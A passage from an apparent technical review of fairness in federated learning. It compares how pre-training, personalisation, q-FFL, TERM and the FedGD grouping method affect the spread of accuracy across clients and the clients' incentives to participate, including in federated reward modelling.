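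On Tiny-ImageNet, however, central pre-training made results more even. The datasets also differed when the server held some of the pre-training data. Central pre-training then raised variance from 53 to 71 on CIFAR-100 and lowered it from 62 to 39 on Tiny-ImageNet. Chu and colleagues present greater variance as a general weakness of central pre-training, but the results in their appendix support that only for CIFAR-100. Pre-training on a sample of the much larger ImageNet gave a similar result for CIFAR-100 tasks, with a variance of 67 after central pre-training and 31 after CoPreFL, which used the same data divided among simulated clients.

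Some of the variance in the table is noise, because each client had only about 60 test images on average. When the new clients' data were identically distributed, real differences between clients should have been close to zero, yet the variance on CIFAR-100 was still between 14 and 22 across the four starts. Noise of that size could explain small differences in variance, but not the difference between 69 and 35.

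CoPreFL's lead also depends on the number of clients in each pre-training round. The results above used 20 clients per round, and CoPreFL's variance on CIFAR-100 was 14 lower than that of the best of three other federated pre-training methods. With 15 and 30 clients per round, it was only 1 and 3 lower, although CoPreFL still had the lowest variance and the highest accuracy every time.

Fairness during pre-training does not automatically carry over to new clients. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues designed q-FFL, one of those three methods, to give clients with high losses more influence. Pre-training with q-FFL led to a variance of 89 on the CIFAR-100 tasks, against 65 for pre-training with FedAvg. It worked better as the training method for the new clients, giving an accuracy of 82.7% and a variance of 25 when training started from CoPreFL. In this experiment, though, starting from CoPreFL improved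 fairness more than training with q-FFL did. Central pre-training followed by q-FFL gave 79.3% and 47, which is worse on both counts than CoPreFL followed by plain FedAvg.

### The price of evenness

For Tiny-ImageNet, Chu and colleagues report CoPreFL's results at five values of $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Accuracy (%) | Variance | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (total loss only) | 86.33 | 39.81 | 6.3 |
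| 0.75 | 85.19 | 39.31 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 85.23 | 35.40 | 5.9 |
| 0.25 | 84.04 | 35.88 | 6.0 |
| 0 (variance only) | 83.11 | 24.70 | 5.0 |

Moving $\gamma$ from 1 to 0 lowers accuracy by 3.2 points and variance by 38%. Most of the drop in variance occurs between 0.25 and 0, as expected from the weights in the meta-loss. By the same rule of thumb as before, the lowest of ten clients would score about 77% at $\gamma=1$ and 75% at $\gamma=0$. The variance may therefore have fallen because the best-served clients lost accuracy, with no gain for the worst-served.

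The table also helps to separate the effects of CoPreFL's two components. Setting $\gamma=1$ removes the variance term, and CoPreFL then has about the same variance as Per-FedAvg but 3 points higher accuracy. On this dataset, the higher accuracy seems to come from testing and correcting the temporary global model, and the more even accuracy across clients from the variance term. The CIFAR-100 result is harder to explain this way because it used $\gamma=0.75$, at which the variance term has little influence.

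A server can also penalise the variance of gradients during the main training. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025) do this in *FAIRVAR* and report more even accuracies across clients, with average accuracy that matches or beats that of other fairness methods. The result is again a single shared model, which clients could fine-tune like any other shared start.

Chu and colleagues designed CoPreFL to produce one good global model for a group of clients, and they distinguish this aim from that of Per-FedAvg. No client in their tests fine-tunes the model, so we cannot tell from their results whether the advantage in evenness would remain after personalisation. The tests also include no tailored start for comparison.

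### Calibre: measuring the spread after personalisation

In *Calibre*, Chen, Su and Li (2024) measured fairness after each client had built its own model. The clients train a shared encoder together without labels, using self-supervised learning. In the main version, each client makes two altered copies of every image and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar features and to give different images dissimilar features. They reason that clients differ mainly in their labels, so a model trained without labels is less likely to favour the common ones.

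The encoder blurred the classes together when trained this way alone, so Calibre adds two terms to the loss. Each client groups its images into clusters by their features and computes the centre of each cluster, called a prototype. One term pulls images towards their prototypes, and the other makes the prototypes from the two sets of altered copies agree. The server also factors in how far each client's images lie from their prototypes when it averages the encoders. After 200 rounds, every client receives the same encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its own labelled images.

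The most useful comparison for Calibre is FedAvg followed by fine-tuning of the last layer. Both methods give all clients the same encoder and a similar small part to train, so differences in their results come mainly from the shared starting parameters. With 100 clients and a Dirichlet setting of 0.3, Calibre's mean accuracy was 3.0 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 points higher on CIFAR-100. Its variance across clients was 23.8% lower, or about 13% lower in standard deviation.

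Calibre was not always the most even method. When every client held a fixed number of classes, two other personalised methods, APFL and FedBABU, had lower variance. Chen, Su and Li describe the differences, 0.0031 and 0.0048, as small. But they report a standard deviation of 10.6 points for Calibre with two CIFAR-10 classes per client, which is a variance of only 0.011 on the same scale. A difference of 0.003 would make Calibre's variance more than a third higher than its rival's.

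Tests without Calibre's two extra terms also cast doubt on the idea that training without labels is fair in itself. The table gives results for three self-supervised techniques on the same CIFAR-10 split, with and without those terms.

| Technique | Alone: mean accuracy (SD) | With both terms: mean accuracy (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 54.7 (14.3) | 89.2 (10.6) |
| SwAV | 85.0 (15.1) | 81.4 (11.9) |
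| SMoG | 86.2 (11.3) | 80.1 (11.2) |

SimCLR alone was inaccurate and uneven across clients, and the extra terms improved both. With SwAV, they made results more even but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. With SMoG, they lowered accuracy by 6 points and barely changed the spread.

A shared start helps clients that join late, because they need no history with the server. Chen, Su and Li held back 50 clients from training and then gave them the finished encoder. On these clients, Calibre's mean accuracy was 2.2 points higher than FedBABU's on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 points higher on CIFAR-100. Its variance was also lower on CIFAR-10.

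### Pre-trained language models and the worst-served client

Most federations that work with text now start from a pretrained language model. Two 2026 studies with the same lead author reached opposite conclusions about how this affects the worst-served client.

*When More Parameters Hurt* (Naseer and Shoaib, 2026) divided AG News among ten clients and compared DistilBERT, a pre-trained model with 66 million parameters, with a small text network trained from scratch. Under extreme skew (a Dirichlet setting of 0.1), the worst client scored 30.7% with DistilBERT, which was 50 points below the average. With the small network, the worst client scored 54.5%, 32 points below the average. Under milder skew (a setting of 0.5), the gap was smaller with DistilBERT, at 1.3 points against 3.7. On a set of tweets, DistilBERT had the smaller gap even under extreme skew.

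The comparison was uneven because the small network made five passes over the local data in each round and DistilBERT made only one. The results also come from a single random division of the data. At milder settings, DistilBERT's gap was exactly zero. The study measured accuracy on a common test set, limited to the topics a client holds, so one shared model must score the same for all clients that hold every topic. The small network still showed gaps of 3 to 6 points on the same divisions, which suggests that the two models were not scored the same way.

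In the later study, whose Ditto results appear above, Naseer and colleagues gave both kinds of model equal numbers of local passes and used five divisions of the data for each comparison. Pre-trained models now helped the worst client in nine of ten comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.015 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the one loss was 0.019. Six of the ten results were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Naseer and colleagues attribute the reversal to several changes in method together and do not say how much each contributed.

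A large pre-trained model and a small untrained one differ in architecture as well as starting weights. The study's comparison of three pre-trained models comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting weights, because the models are similar in size and differ mainly in their pre-training text. On sentences from medical abstracts, the model pre-trained on medical abstracts improved the worst client's score by 0.208, the one pre-trained on general web text improved it by 0.140, and the one pre-trained on tweets did not improve it.

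Naseer and colleagues propose choosing a starting model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts hidden words in a sample of the task's text. In all three datasets, the model with the lowest perplexity helped the worst-performing client most. They found this pattern after the measure they had planned to use failed its test. They then predicted the result for one further model, and it fell within their predicted range, but that range was wide, from 0.017 to 0.111.

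When clients adapted the pre-trained models alone, without joint training, the worst client scored 0.22 to 0.58 below the small-network baseline in all five cases tested. The smallest clients seem to have needed both a start that suited the task and the other clients' updates.

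## Whether the answer depends on how fairness is measured

Suppose personalisation changes the accuracies of three clients as follows. The last column gives what each client could reach by training alone.

| Client | Before personalisation (%) | After personalisation (%) | Trained alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 95 | 80 |

Every client gains, and the lowest accuracy rises by 10 points. But the variance across clients rises from 67 to 206, because client C gains 25 points and client A only 10. Jain's index also worsens, from 0.982 to 0.966, because the higher average does not make up for the wider spread.

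This is less fair if fairness is measured by equality, but fairer if it is measured by how well the worst-served client does. A client's willingness to take part depends instead on how its accuracy compares with what it would get by training alone. With the original model, client C would do 10 points better alone, so it has a reason to leave, but after personalisation it does 15 points better by staying.

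If equality were all that mattered, cutting all three clients to 50% would be an improvement because it would bring the variance to zero, even though it would help no one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down, and argues that only someone who values equality above all else, or who expects indirect benefits later, could defend it. Kharaghani and colleagues' definition of fairness rules it out by comparing variances only between models whose average loss is close to the best achievable.

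*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses a measure that falls between average accuracy and the worst-off client's accuracy. It averages the clients' percentage changes in accuracy, weighted by how much data each client has. If two clients have equal amounts of data, a 5-point loss for one at 50% accuracy (a 10% drop) outweighs a 7-point gain for one at 80% (a rise of about 9%). By this measure, the change in the table is an improvement, since the three clients have relative gains of 20%, 25% and 36%.

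Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers on the subject. These papers mainly defined fair performance as lower variance in performance across clients, though an alternative definition used the performance of the worst-served clients. They argue that no single definition is enough.

### q-FFL and TERM: more weight for clients with high losses

The q-FFL method, which Chu and colleagues used as a baseline for pre-training, changes the objective of the shared model. It minimises

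$$\sum_k\frac{p_k}{q+1}F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

where $F_k(w)$ is client $k$'s average loss and $p_k$ is its share of the data. With $q=0$ this is FedAvg's objective. In general, it multiplies each client's gradient by $p_kF_k(w)^q$, so clients with higher losses have more influence. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed a similar objective, TERM. Applied to clients, it minimises

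$$\frac1t\log\Big(\sum_k p_k\,e^{tF_k(w)}\Big)$$

and weights each client's gradient in proportion to $p_ke^{tF_k(w)}$. As $t$ approaches zero, TERM becomes the ordinary average. When $q$ or $t$ is very large, the client with the highest loss dominates.

The relative weight of two clients depends on the ratio of their losses in q-FFL and on the difference between them in TERM. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data and losses of 1.0 and 0.5. With $q=5$, q-FFL gives the first client 32 times the weight of the second, and with $t=5$, TERM gives it about 12 times the weight. If the losses were 2.0 and 1.5 instead, the ratio of the weights would drop to about 4 under q-FFL but stay at about 12 under TERM.

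Li, Beirami and colleagues proved that, for a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, raising $t$ never increases the highest loss or the variance of the losses, and never lowers the average loss. The theorem covers only training losses, so it doesn't guarantee more even test accuracy.

In the experiments of Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, accuracy became more equal across clients and also improved for the worst-off. On the Vehicle data, setting $q=5$ raised the accuracy of the worst tenth of clients from 43.0% to 69.9% and cut the variance in accuracy between clients from 291 to 48. Average accuracy barely changed, while the best tenth of clients lost 1.7 points. That small loss matters for participation, because clients with high accuracy may also have good models of their own.

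### Reddit: a higher floor and a wider spread

In 2023, Iacob and colleagues asked whether fair training could replace personalisation or at least provide a better starting point for it. They judged the results mainly by relative accuracy, and tested three kinds of fine-tuning:

- Freezebase retrains only the top layer of the network.
- Elastic weight consolidation retrains the whole network but adds the penalty $\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}M_i(C_i-G_i)^2$, where $C_i$ and $G_i$ are the client's and the global model's values for parameter $i$. The weight $M_i$ is larger for parameters that matter more to the global model's predictions. Ditto's penalty is similar but treats all parameters alike.
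- Knowledge distillation trains the client's model to match the global model's output probabilities as well as the correct labels.

The first task was to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Iacob and colleagues had enough computing power to fine-tune models for only about 18,500 of them. The table gives relative accuracy, in percentage points, when fine-tuning starts from the FedAvg model.

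| Model | Mean | Worst tenth | Best tenth | Clients below their own local model | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 14.2 | 9.4 | 20.7 | 53 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuned, freezebase | 15.9 | 11.3 | 25.8 | 0 | 29.2 |
| Fine-tuned, elastic weight consolidation | 16.0 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 0 | 36.1 |
| Fine-tuned, knowledge distillation | 15.5 | 11.2 | 24.4 | 0 | 23.1 |

These results resemble the three-client example. Elastic weight consolidation raised the mean and the worst tenth by about 2 points each, and no client did worse than it would have by training alone. Yet the variance nearly tripled, because the best tenth gained 7 points. Within the worst tenth, the variance fell from 20 to 3.

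The improvement in participation is smaller than "53 to 0" suggests, because 53 clients are only 0.3% of those tested. Most Reddit users had little reason to leave, since a model trained on one user's posts predicted the next word correctly only 4.5% of the time. Iacob and colleagues don't count the clients that lost accuracy compared with the FedAvg model, so some may have been harmed. All clients fine-tuned from a shared initialisation, so this result is about personalisation in general.

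Fair training did not help on Reddit. With $q=0.1$, 50 clients instead of 53 scored below their own local model, and the results after fine-tuning were almost the same as from FedAvg. With $q=5$, the variance of accuracy fell from 9.2 to 8.0, but average accuracy fell from 18.6% to 14.8%, the worst tenth from 14.8% to 11.7% and the best tenth from 24.6% to 20.2%. This is levelling down, because the $q=5$ model would count as fairer by variance alone even though all three accuracy figures were lower. TERM failed even on variance, which was almost 40.

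### Handwriting: more equal accuracy, less reason to take part

The second task used handwritten characters from 350 FEMNIST writers. With $q=10$, q-FFL made accuracy more even across clients, as intended. It cut the variance of accuracy from 433 to 320, raised worst-tenth accuracy from 35.7% to 42.1% and raised the average by about a point. But the number of clients that did worse than their own local model rose from 16 to 39. The next table again gives relative accuracy in points, and fine-tuning here means freezebase.

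| Model | Mean | Worst tenth | Clients below their own local model | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 29.0 | 2.7 | 16 | 338 |
| FedAvg, fine-tuned | 29.0 | 2.7 | 17 | 335 |
| q-FFL | 30.3 | −14.8 | 39 | 673 |
| q-FFL, fine-tuned | 28.6 | 2.7 | 12 | 321 |
| TERM | 22.8 | −17.1 | 56 | 627 |
| TERM, fine-tuned | 21.3 | 0.8 | 15 | 201 |

Under q-FFL, the variance of accuracy fell by a quarter, but the variance of relative accuracy doubled. The tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy and the tenth with the lowest relative accuracy are largely different clients. Those with the lowest accuracy have hard or unusual data, and many of them still gain from the federation because their local models are also poor. Those with the lowest relative accuracy could do very well alone. Iacob and colleagues found that all the clients that did worse than their own local model had high local accuracy,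 and they suggest that concentrating on high losses harms this group.

Each client had only about 23 test images on average, so one image moves its accuracy by more than 4 points. That could easily explain the difference between 12 and 17 clients, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 17 points in the worst tenth.

All three models received the same fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned rows isolate the effect of the shared start. The q-FFL and FedAvg starts ended close together, with means of 28.6 and 29.0. Fine-tuning therefore reversed q-FFL's harm to participation, but it also removed q-FFL's lead in the mean. The effect of the TERM start lasted through fine-tuning. It gave the lowest variance in the table, but its mean was almost 8 points below the FedAvg start's, and its worst tenth was also lower. Iacob and colleagues took the setting $t=1$ from earlier work without tuning it,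 so a different value might do better.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues also found only a small effect when they used their objective to train a starting model for fine-tuning. They combined q-FFL with MAML, the meta-learning method behind Per-FedAvg, and tested it on new handwriting tasks with five steps of fine-tuning each. Compared with ordinary MAML, the variance fell from 93 to 86 and worst-tenth accuracy rose from 61.2% to 62.5%. The margins of error on the two variances were 23 and 28, so this is weak evidence that a fair starting model leads to fair personalised models.

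On CIFAR-10, the shared model beat every client's local model, so no method left any client behind in relative accuracy. The number of clients left behind therefore could not distinguish the methods.

### Training with the personalisation loss

Iacob and colleagues argue that a federation can keep every client only if the worst-served clients do at least as well as they would by training alone, and the clients with the best local models get especially high accuracy. Methods such as q-FFL may meet the first condition but tend to sacrifice the second.

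They proposed using the fine-tuning losses during federated training, which they call personalisation-aware federated learning. In their test, clients trained normally for the first half of the rounds, then added either the distillation loss or the elastic-weight penalty for the second half, so that local training would do the least damage to what the global model had already learned. The server still produced one model for all clients.

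On Reddit, distillation cut the number of clients that did worse than their own local model from 53 to 27. It also raised the worst tenth's relative accuracy from 9.4 to 10.0 points, but the variance rose slightly, from 13.3 to 15.0. The elastic-weight penalty raised the number of such clients from 53 to 108. On FEMNIST, the penalty lowered that number from 16 to 13, but it also lowered the mean by 1.4 points and the worst tenth by 1.2. Distillation left the number at 16.

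Distillation's advantage on Reddit disappeared once clients fine-tuned. When they fine-tuned with elastic weight consolidation, the mean was 15.8 points starting from the distilled model and 16.0 starting from the FedAvg model. Distillation may therefore help clients that cannot fine-tune, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer it as a way to produce the starting model for clients that can.

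### When clients are free to leave

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains why comparison with a local model matters for institutions. Hospitals and companies pay for computing, networking and legal compliance, so they may leave if the shared model doesn't perform better than their local one. Each departure also leaves less data for training the shared model.

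In FedUCA, each client compares the new global model with its own last model on held-out data. It trains from the global model if that does better, and otherwise continues from its own, which is a simple form of personalised initialization. The server also adjusts each client's weight in the average so that more clients will accept the global model. Because FedUCA changes both the initialization and the averaging, we could not tell from better retention alone which change was responsible.

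*Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2022) trains a shared model to beat as many clients' local models as possible. Its method, MaxFL, gives the most weight to clients for which the shared and local models are about equally good. If the shared model's loss is 4 units higher than the local one's, the client gets about a fourteenth of that weight. Maximising participation can therefore mean giving little weight to the clients that the shared model suits least, whereas q-FFL would give more weight to clients with high losses.

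Cho and colleagues let clients leave after round 10 of 200. On Fashion-MNIST, the final MaxFL model beat the local models of 37% of clients, compared with 4% for FedAvg and none for q-FFL. These figures partly reflect the departures, because a method that loses clients early has less data to train on.

In a separate test, every client took five local steps from the final shared model. The resulting personal models beat local models for 38% of clients with FedAvg, 45% with Per-FedAvg and 55% with MaxFL. Here the shared starting point made a difference even after fine-tuning, perhaps because five steps are too few to erase its effect. On tweets, the shares were 25%, 24% and 36%, with margins of error of 5 to 10 percentage points.

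The number of clients that benefit does not measure how much they benefit. Among new Fashion-MNIST clients, the MaxFL model beat 55% of the local models, while the FedAvg model beat only 8%. But when each client could use the better of its local model and the global model, average accuracy was 98.8% with MaxFL and 98.5% with FedAvg.

The result also depends on how well clients do by training alone. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault, 2026) measured how often 30 clients did at least as well in the federation as alone, after counting costs and payments between clients. On a very uneven split of CIFAR-10, they did so in 88% of cases when each client trained a private final layer, and in 14% when they all used the shared one. On an equally uneven split of MNIST digits, private layers raised the share only from 20% to 43%. About half of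 those clients already scored at least 99% alone, which left them almost no room to improve.

Meghrazi and colleagues combined the private layers with rules that let clients limit their contributions. The private layers did slightly better on CIFAR-10 without those rules, reaching 91%, so the layers were responsible for the gain. This is good evidence that personalisation can give clients a reason to stay, but the clients shared the rest of the network and did not have personalised initializations.

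Participation and fairness do not always conflict. *Models of fairness in federated learning*, a theoretical paper from 2021, considers cases in which clients with less data have higher errors. It proves that under plain averaging, if a smaller client's error is more than proportionally higher, at least one client would do better alone. A federation that every client has reason to join therefore avoids that degree of inequality, but it can still have large differences in accuracy. In the three-client example, client C needs at least 80% to stay, so accuracy can be equalised without losing C only if the other two also reach at least 80%.

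### Different rankings of the same models

Even measures of equality can rank the same methods differently. Divi and colleagues tested four methods on ten CIFAR-10 clients, each with images from four classes, and applied four such measures to the clients' improvements from personalisation. Per-FedAvg was the fairest by variance, but PersFL was the fairest by Jain's index, entropy and cosine similarity (how closely the list of improvements points in the same direction as a list of equal ones).

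The client-by-client results explain the disagreement. Improvements averaged 22.0 points with Per-FedAvg (standard deviation 4.4) and 36.9 points with PersFL (standard deviation 5.0). PersFL's improvements therefore varied more in absolute terms but less relative to their average. All ten clients were at least 13 points more accurate with PersFL, so choosing Per-FedAvg for its lower variance would have reduced accuracy for every client.

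The three measures that put PersFL first include cosine similarity and Jain's index. When the improvements are positive, cosine similarity is the square root of Jain's index, so the two always give the same ranking, and reporting both adds no independent evidence.

The answer also depends on which quantity is measured. *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* defines fairness by the variance of the clients' training losses, a measure that would miss the overfitting that Pillutla and colleagues found.

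### What a study should report

Some measures favour one answer because of the baseline they use, so when a study reports only one of them, that choice partly determines its answer. The number of clients harmed relative to the global model is zero for the global model by definition, so personalisation can only increase it. The number of clients that do worse than they would with their own local model tends to fall with fine-tuning, because training on a client's own data moves its model towards the one it would have trained alone.

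Personalisation usually raises both average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients when clients have enough data, as on Reddit. Both can fall when data are scarce, as they did with fine-tuning on the film reviews in *pFL-Bench*. The variance in accuracy between clients is less predictable because it depends on whether the worst-served or best-served clients gain more. Fine-tuning lowered it on EMNIST but nearly tripled it on Reddit.

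Publishing each client's accuracy under every model is most useful, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they consider important. Divi and colleagues found that only one of 12 papers on personalised methods reported accuracy per user. When there are too many clients for a table, a plot of relative accuracy against local accuracy, like those of Iacob and colleagues, still shows which clients lose accuracy.

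To judge a personalised initialisation, readers need five results for each client: one from a model trained only on that client's data, and one each from the shared and personalised initialisations before and after the same fine-tuning. The local model must be properly trained, because a weak one exaggerates the benefit of federation. Cho and colleagues trained theirs for only 100 steps, while Meghrazi and colleagues trained theirs to convergence. Readers also need the number of test examples per client and the variation between repeated runs to tell which gains and losses are larger than chance.

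## Whether clients' disagreement and unequal group sizes change the answer

Most of the experiments so far leave out clients that want opposite labels for the same input, which is the hardest case for a single model. Such clients are common in the training of language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to a prompt, then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Given the same pair, one person may choose the simple explanation and another the technical one.

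The obvious way to handle clients' conflicting preferences is to keep them apart. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) gives the example of a doctor in intensive care and a casual user judging restaurant suggestions, whose preferences "should not be averaged away". Its method gives each client a personal adapter, a small set of trainable parameters, on top of a base model that the server still averages. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced FedBiscuit, which groups similar clients, much as IFCA does, and trains a separate reward model for each group.

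Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether clients with opposite preferences need different starting models. Every client fine-tuned each starting model in the same way, so the results are about the choice of starting model, not personalisation in general.

### A group's own start against a shared one

Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write pairs of answers, half contrasting elementary level with PhD level and half contrasting humorous with not humorous. They then simulated 40 clients in four groups: simple and humorous, simple and serious, advanced and humorous, and advanced and serious. Each client had 1,300 labelled pairs and kept 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The reward model was Qwen2-0.5B, a small pre-trained language model with frozen weights, so only its adapters differed between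 starts.

The experiment compared three starts:

- **Pooled data.** One computer trains a single model on every client's pairs, with opposite preferences mixed in the same batches.
- **True groups.** One computer trains a separate model for each group on that group's pooled pairs. A real federation would not know the groups in advance.
- **FedAvg.** Five clients per round train the shared model for 30 steps each.

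The table shows mean test accuracy with ten clients in each group, after 200 rounds of FedAvg or the same number of updates on pooled data.

| Start | Before fine-tuning (%) | After ten local steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 50.45 | 52.15 |
| True groups | 92.20 | 91.45 |
| FedAvg | 50.40 | 93.45 |

Before fine-tuning, the FedAvg start was no more accurate than chance overall, and its accuracy was very uneven, at about 20% for the simple and serious group and 80% for the advanced and humorous group. These two groups disagree on every contrast, so their accuracies should add up to about 100%. After ten fine-tuning steps, which use only 160 pairs, the FedAvg start was more accurate than the true-group starts, and all four groups were above 90%.

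The final lead of two points is less important than the speed of the recovery. With 2,000 test pairs in total, the sampling error of that difference is about 0.8 points if the two results are treated as independent, excluding variation between training runs. The comparison also changes both the grouping and the training method, since the true-group models were trained centrally and the shared model was trained by federated learning.

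Kim's (2026) dissertation, *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models*, which contains an earlier version of the study, used federated training for both the true-group models and the shared start. On the synthetic data, the true-group models again started ahead, and the shared FedAvg start again overtook them after a little fine-tuning. Kim also tested starts from discovered clusters that matched the four groups. The shared start was behind in every group before fine-tuning and ahead in every group after about ten steps, so its higher average did not come with a loss for any group.

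### Why a start at chance can adapt quickly

Kim and colleagues divide what a client must learn into two parts. The first is to recognise how two answers differ, such as which one is simpler. The second is to know which the client prefers, such as the simpler or the more complex answer. Averaging the clients' models reinforces the first part because all clients need it, but their updates for the second part cancel because their preferences disagree.

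Suppose the model scores an answer by multiplying its simplicity by a number $s$. Clients who prefer simple answers train $s$ to +3, and clients who prefer complex ones train it to −3. If the two groups are the same size, the server's average is 0. The shared model then scores all answers equally, but it can already measure simplicity, so each client needs only a few training steps to move $s$ toward its own preference.

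The reward margins fit this explanation. A margin $m$ is the score of the answer the client prefers minus the score of the other answer, so the model is right when $m$ is positive. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. With equal groups, the FedAvg start had an average margin of +2.4 on the pairs it got right and −2.3 on those it got wrong. The averages were +22.9 and −12.4 for the true-group starts, and +16.0 and −15.8 for the pooled start. The loss has a large gradient on the wrong pairs in all three cases, but under the FedAvg start their margins need to rise much less to become positive.

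The second piece of evidence is the gradient quotient, which Dauphin and Schoenholz introduced in *MetaInit* (2019) to find good random weights for new networks. It measures how much one training step changes the gradient, which sets the direction and strength of the next step. Each parameter's value is its gradient after the step divided by its gradient before the step, minus 1, with the sign ignored. The quotient is the average of these values over all parameters. If the gradient of a two-parameter model changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the quotient is about 0.5. If it changes to (1, −1), the quotient is 1. A value near zero means that successive steps move the parameters in the same direction, so their effects add up.

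The average quotient was 0.10 for the FedAvg start, 0.86 for the true-group starts and 1.14 for the pooled start. One training step would have improved the margin on 96% of the test pairs that the FedAvg start got wrong, and ten steps corrected 92% of them. For the pooled start, the figures were 62% and 21%. Ten steps corrected only 26% of the true-group starts' errors, but those starts made few errors to begin with, probably on the hardest pairs.

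These measurements show how the starts differ but do not prove that small margins or low quotients cause fast adaptation. A low quotient also does not guarantee high accuracy, because it measures how steady the training steps are, not how much the model has already learned.

The advantage of FedAvg over pooled training also depended on training settings. It grew as clients took more local steps before averaging, from one to 30, and largely disappeared when Kim and colleagues reduced the learning rate tenfold. Apparently, each client's model needs to move some way towards that client's preferences before the server averages the models. The resulting divergence between clients' models, which FedInit is designed to limit, seems to help here.

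A client that cannot fine-tune gets none of these benefits. *APPA* (2026) studies groups that must share one language model, and reports that averaging their rewards serves the worst-off groups poorly. Adjusting the groups' weights according to their past results improved the worst group's alignment by up to 28%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also found that such weighting helps the worst-served groups. When clients have opposite preferences, a shared initialization can be fair to them only if they then fine-tune it.

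### When more clients share one preference

Kim and colleagues then changed the group sizes to 15, 15, 5 and 5, so that 30 clients preferred simple answers and 10 preferred advanced ones. After 200 rounds, plain FedAvg no longer produced an initialization that clients could adapt quickly.

| Start | Before fine-tuning (%) | After ten local steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 59.85 | 60.50 |
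| True groups | 92.10 | 91.50 |
| FedAvg | 61.80 | 61.75 |
| FedAvg with equal sampling of groups | 54.95 | 92.35 |

The average margin on the pairs that FedAvg got wrong was now −27.0. One step of fine-tuning would still have improved the margin on 97% of these pairs, but ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

Initial accuracy ranged from 98% for the simple and humorous group to about 10% for the advanced and serious group. A model that always chose simple over advanced answers and humorous over serious ones would have similar scores. It would be right on every pair for the first group, half the pairs for each of the two middle groups, and none for the last, for an average of 62.5%. The other three groups remained behind the first even after 80 local steps.

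Kim and colleagues attribute this to opposing updates no longer cancelling. In the example with $s$, 30 clients at +3 and 10 at −3 average to +1.5, so the minority starts on the wrong side of zero and has further to go than the majority.

However, unequal group sizes do not fully explain why some groups lagged. The simple and serious group was among those that lagged, although it was one of the two largest. Preferences about humour were split evenly, 20 clients to 20, so group sizes would not have pushed the model towards humorous answers.

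The size of the margins is also surprising. If a fraction $p$ of clients prefer one kind of answer, and the model cannot tell the clients apart, the average loss is lowest when that answer leads by

$$m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With three quarters of clients on one side, this is only about 1.1. Margins near 27 must therefore come largely from how training proceeded. One possible reason is that five clients can never split evenly between two preferences, so every round favours one of them. Another is that the optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients, which may let clients that already agree with the model keep pushing it further in the same direction. The experiments test neither possibility.

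To correct the imbalance, Kim and colleagues changed only how the server picks clients. Each round included one client from each of the four groups and a fifth chosen at random. The resulting model started closer to chance, and all four groups passed 90% within ten steps. Equal sampling also makes the mix of clients vary less from round to round, which may account for some of the improvement.

Longer training achieved nearly as much without knowledge of the groups. After 400 rounds, plain FedAvg had an initial accuracy of 55.60% and reached 90.55% after ten local steps. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows federated training but does not prevent it. Accuracy differed sharply between 200 and 400 rounds, so the result also depends heavily on when training stops. Kim reports in the dissertation that the single start also remained best with unequal groups, so the failure at 200 rounds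 may not be typical.

### FedGD: discover the groups, then share one start

Equal sampling requires the server to know which group each client belongs to. FedGD, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, discovers the groups in the first half of training:

1. The server keeps $K$ expert models and one reference model, and assigns each client to an expert at random.
2. In each round, the server samples clients so that every current group has an equal chance of being represented. Each selected client trains its group's expert and returns it.
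3. The server updates each expert using all the models returned by its group since the last regrouping. It updates the reference model by averaging all the models returned in that round.
4. Every 20 rounds, each client tests all the experts on its validation data and joins the one with the lowest loss. The server then resets every expert to the reference model, so that earlier mistakes in grouping do not persist.

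Halfway through training, the server fixes the groups and discards both the experts and the reference model. It trains a new reward model for the remaining rounds, sampling the groups equally and giving each participating group the same weight in the average. FedGD uses clustering to decide who trains this model, but every client then fine-tunes from the same shared start. Like the meta-learned starts described earlier, it aims for a model that adapts quickly, but it changes the sampling rather than the loss.

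When the server started the second half afresh, accuracy after ten local steps was 94.55% with equal groups, compared with 87.95% when it continued from the reference model. With unequal groups, the figures were 92.35% and 91.00%. The groupings took about 140 rounds to settle with equal groups and 100 with unequal ones, so the reference model had spent much of its training on unreliable groups.

With four experts and unequal groups, FedGD found the true groups exactly. Finding the exact groups was not necessary for similar accuracy, because accuracy after ten steps was 91.00% with two experts, 92.80% with three and 92.35% with four.

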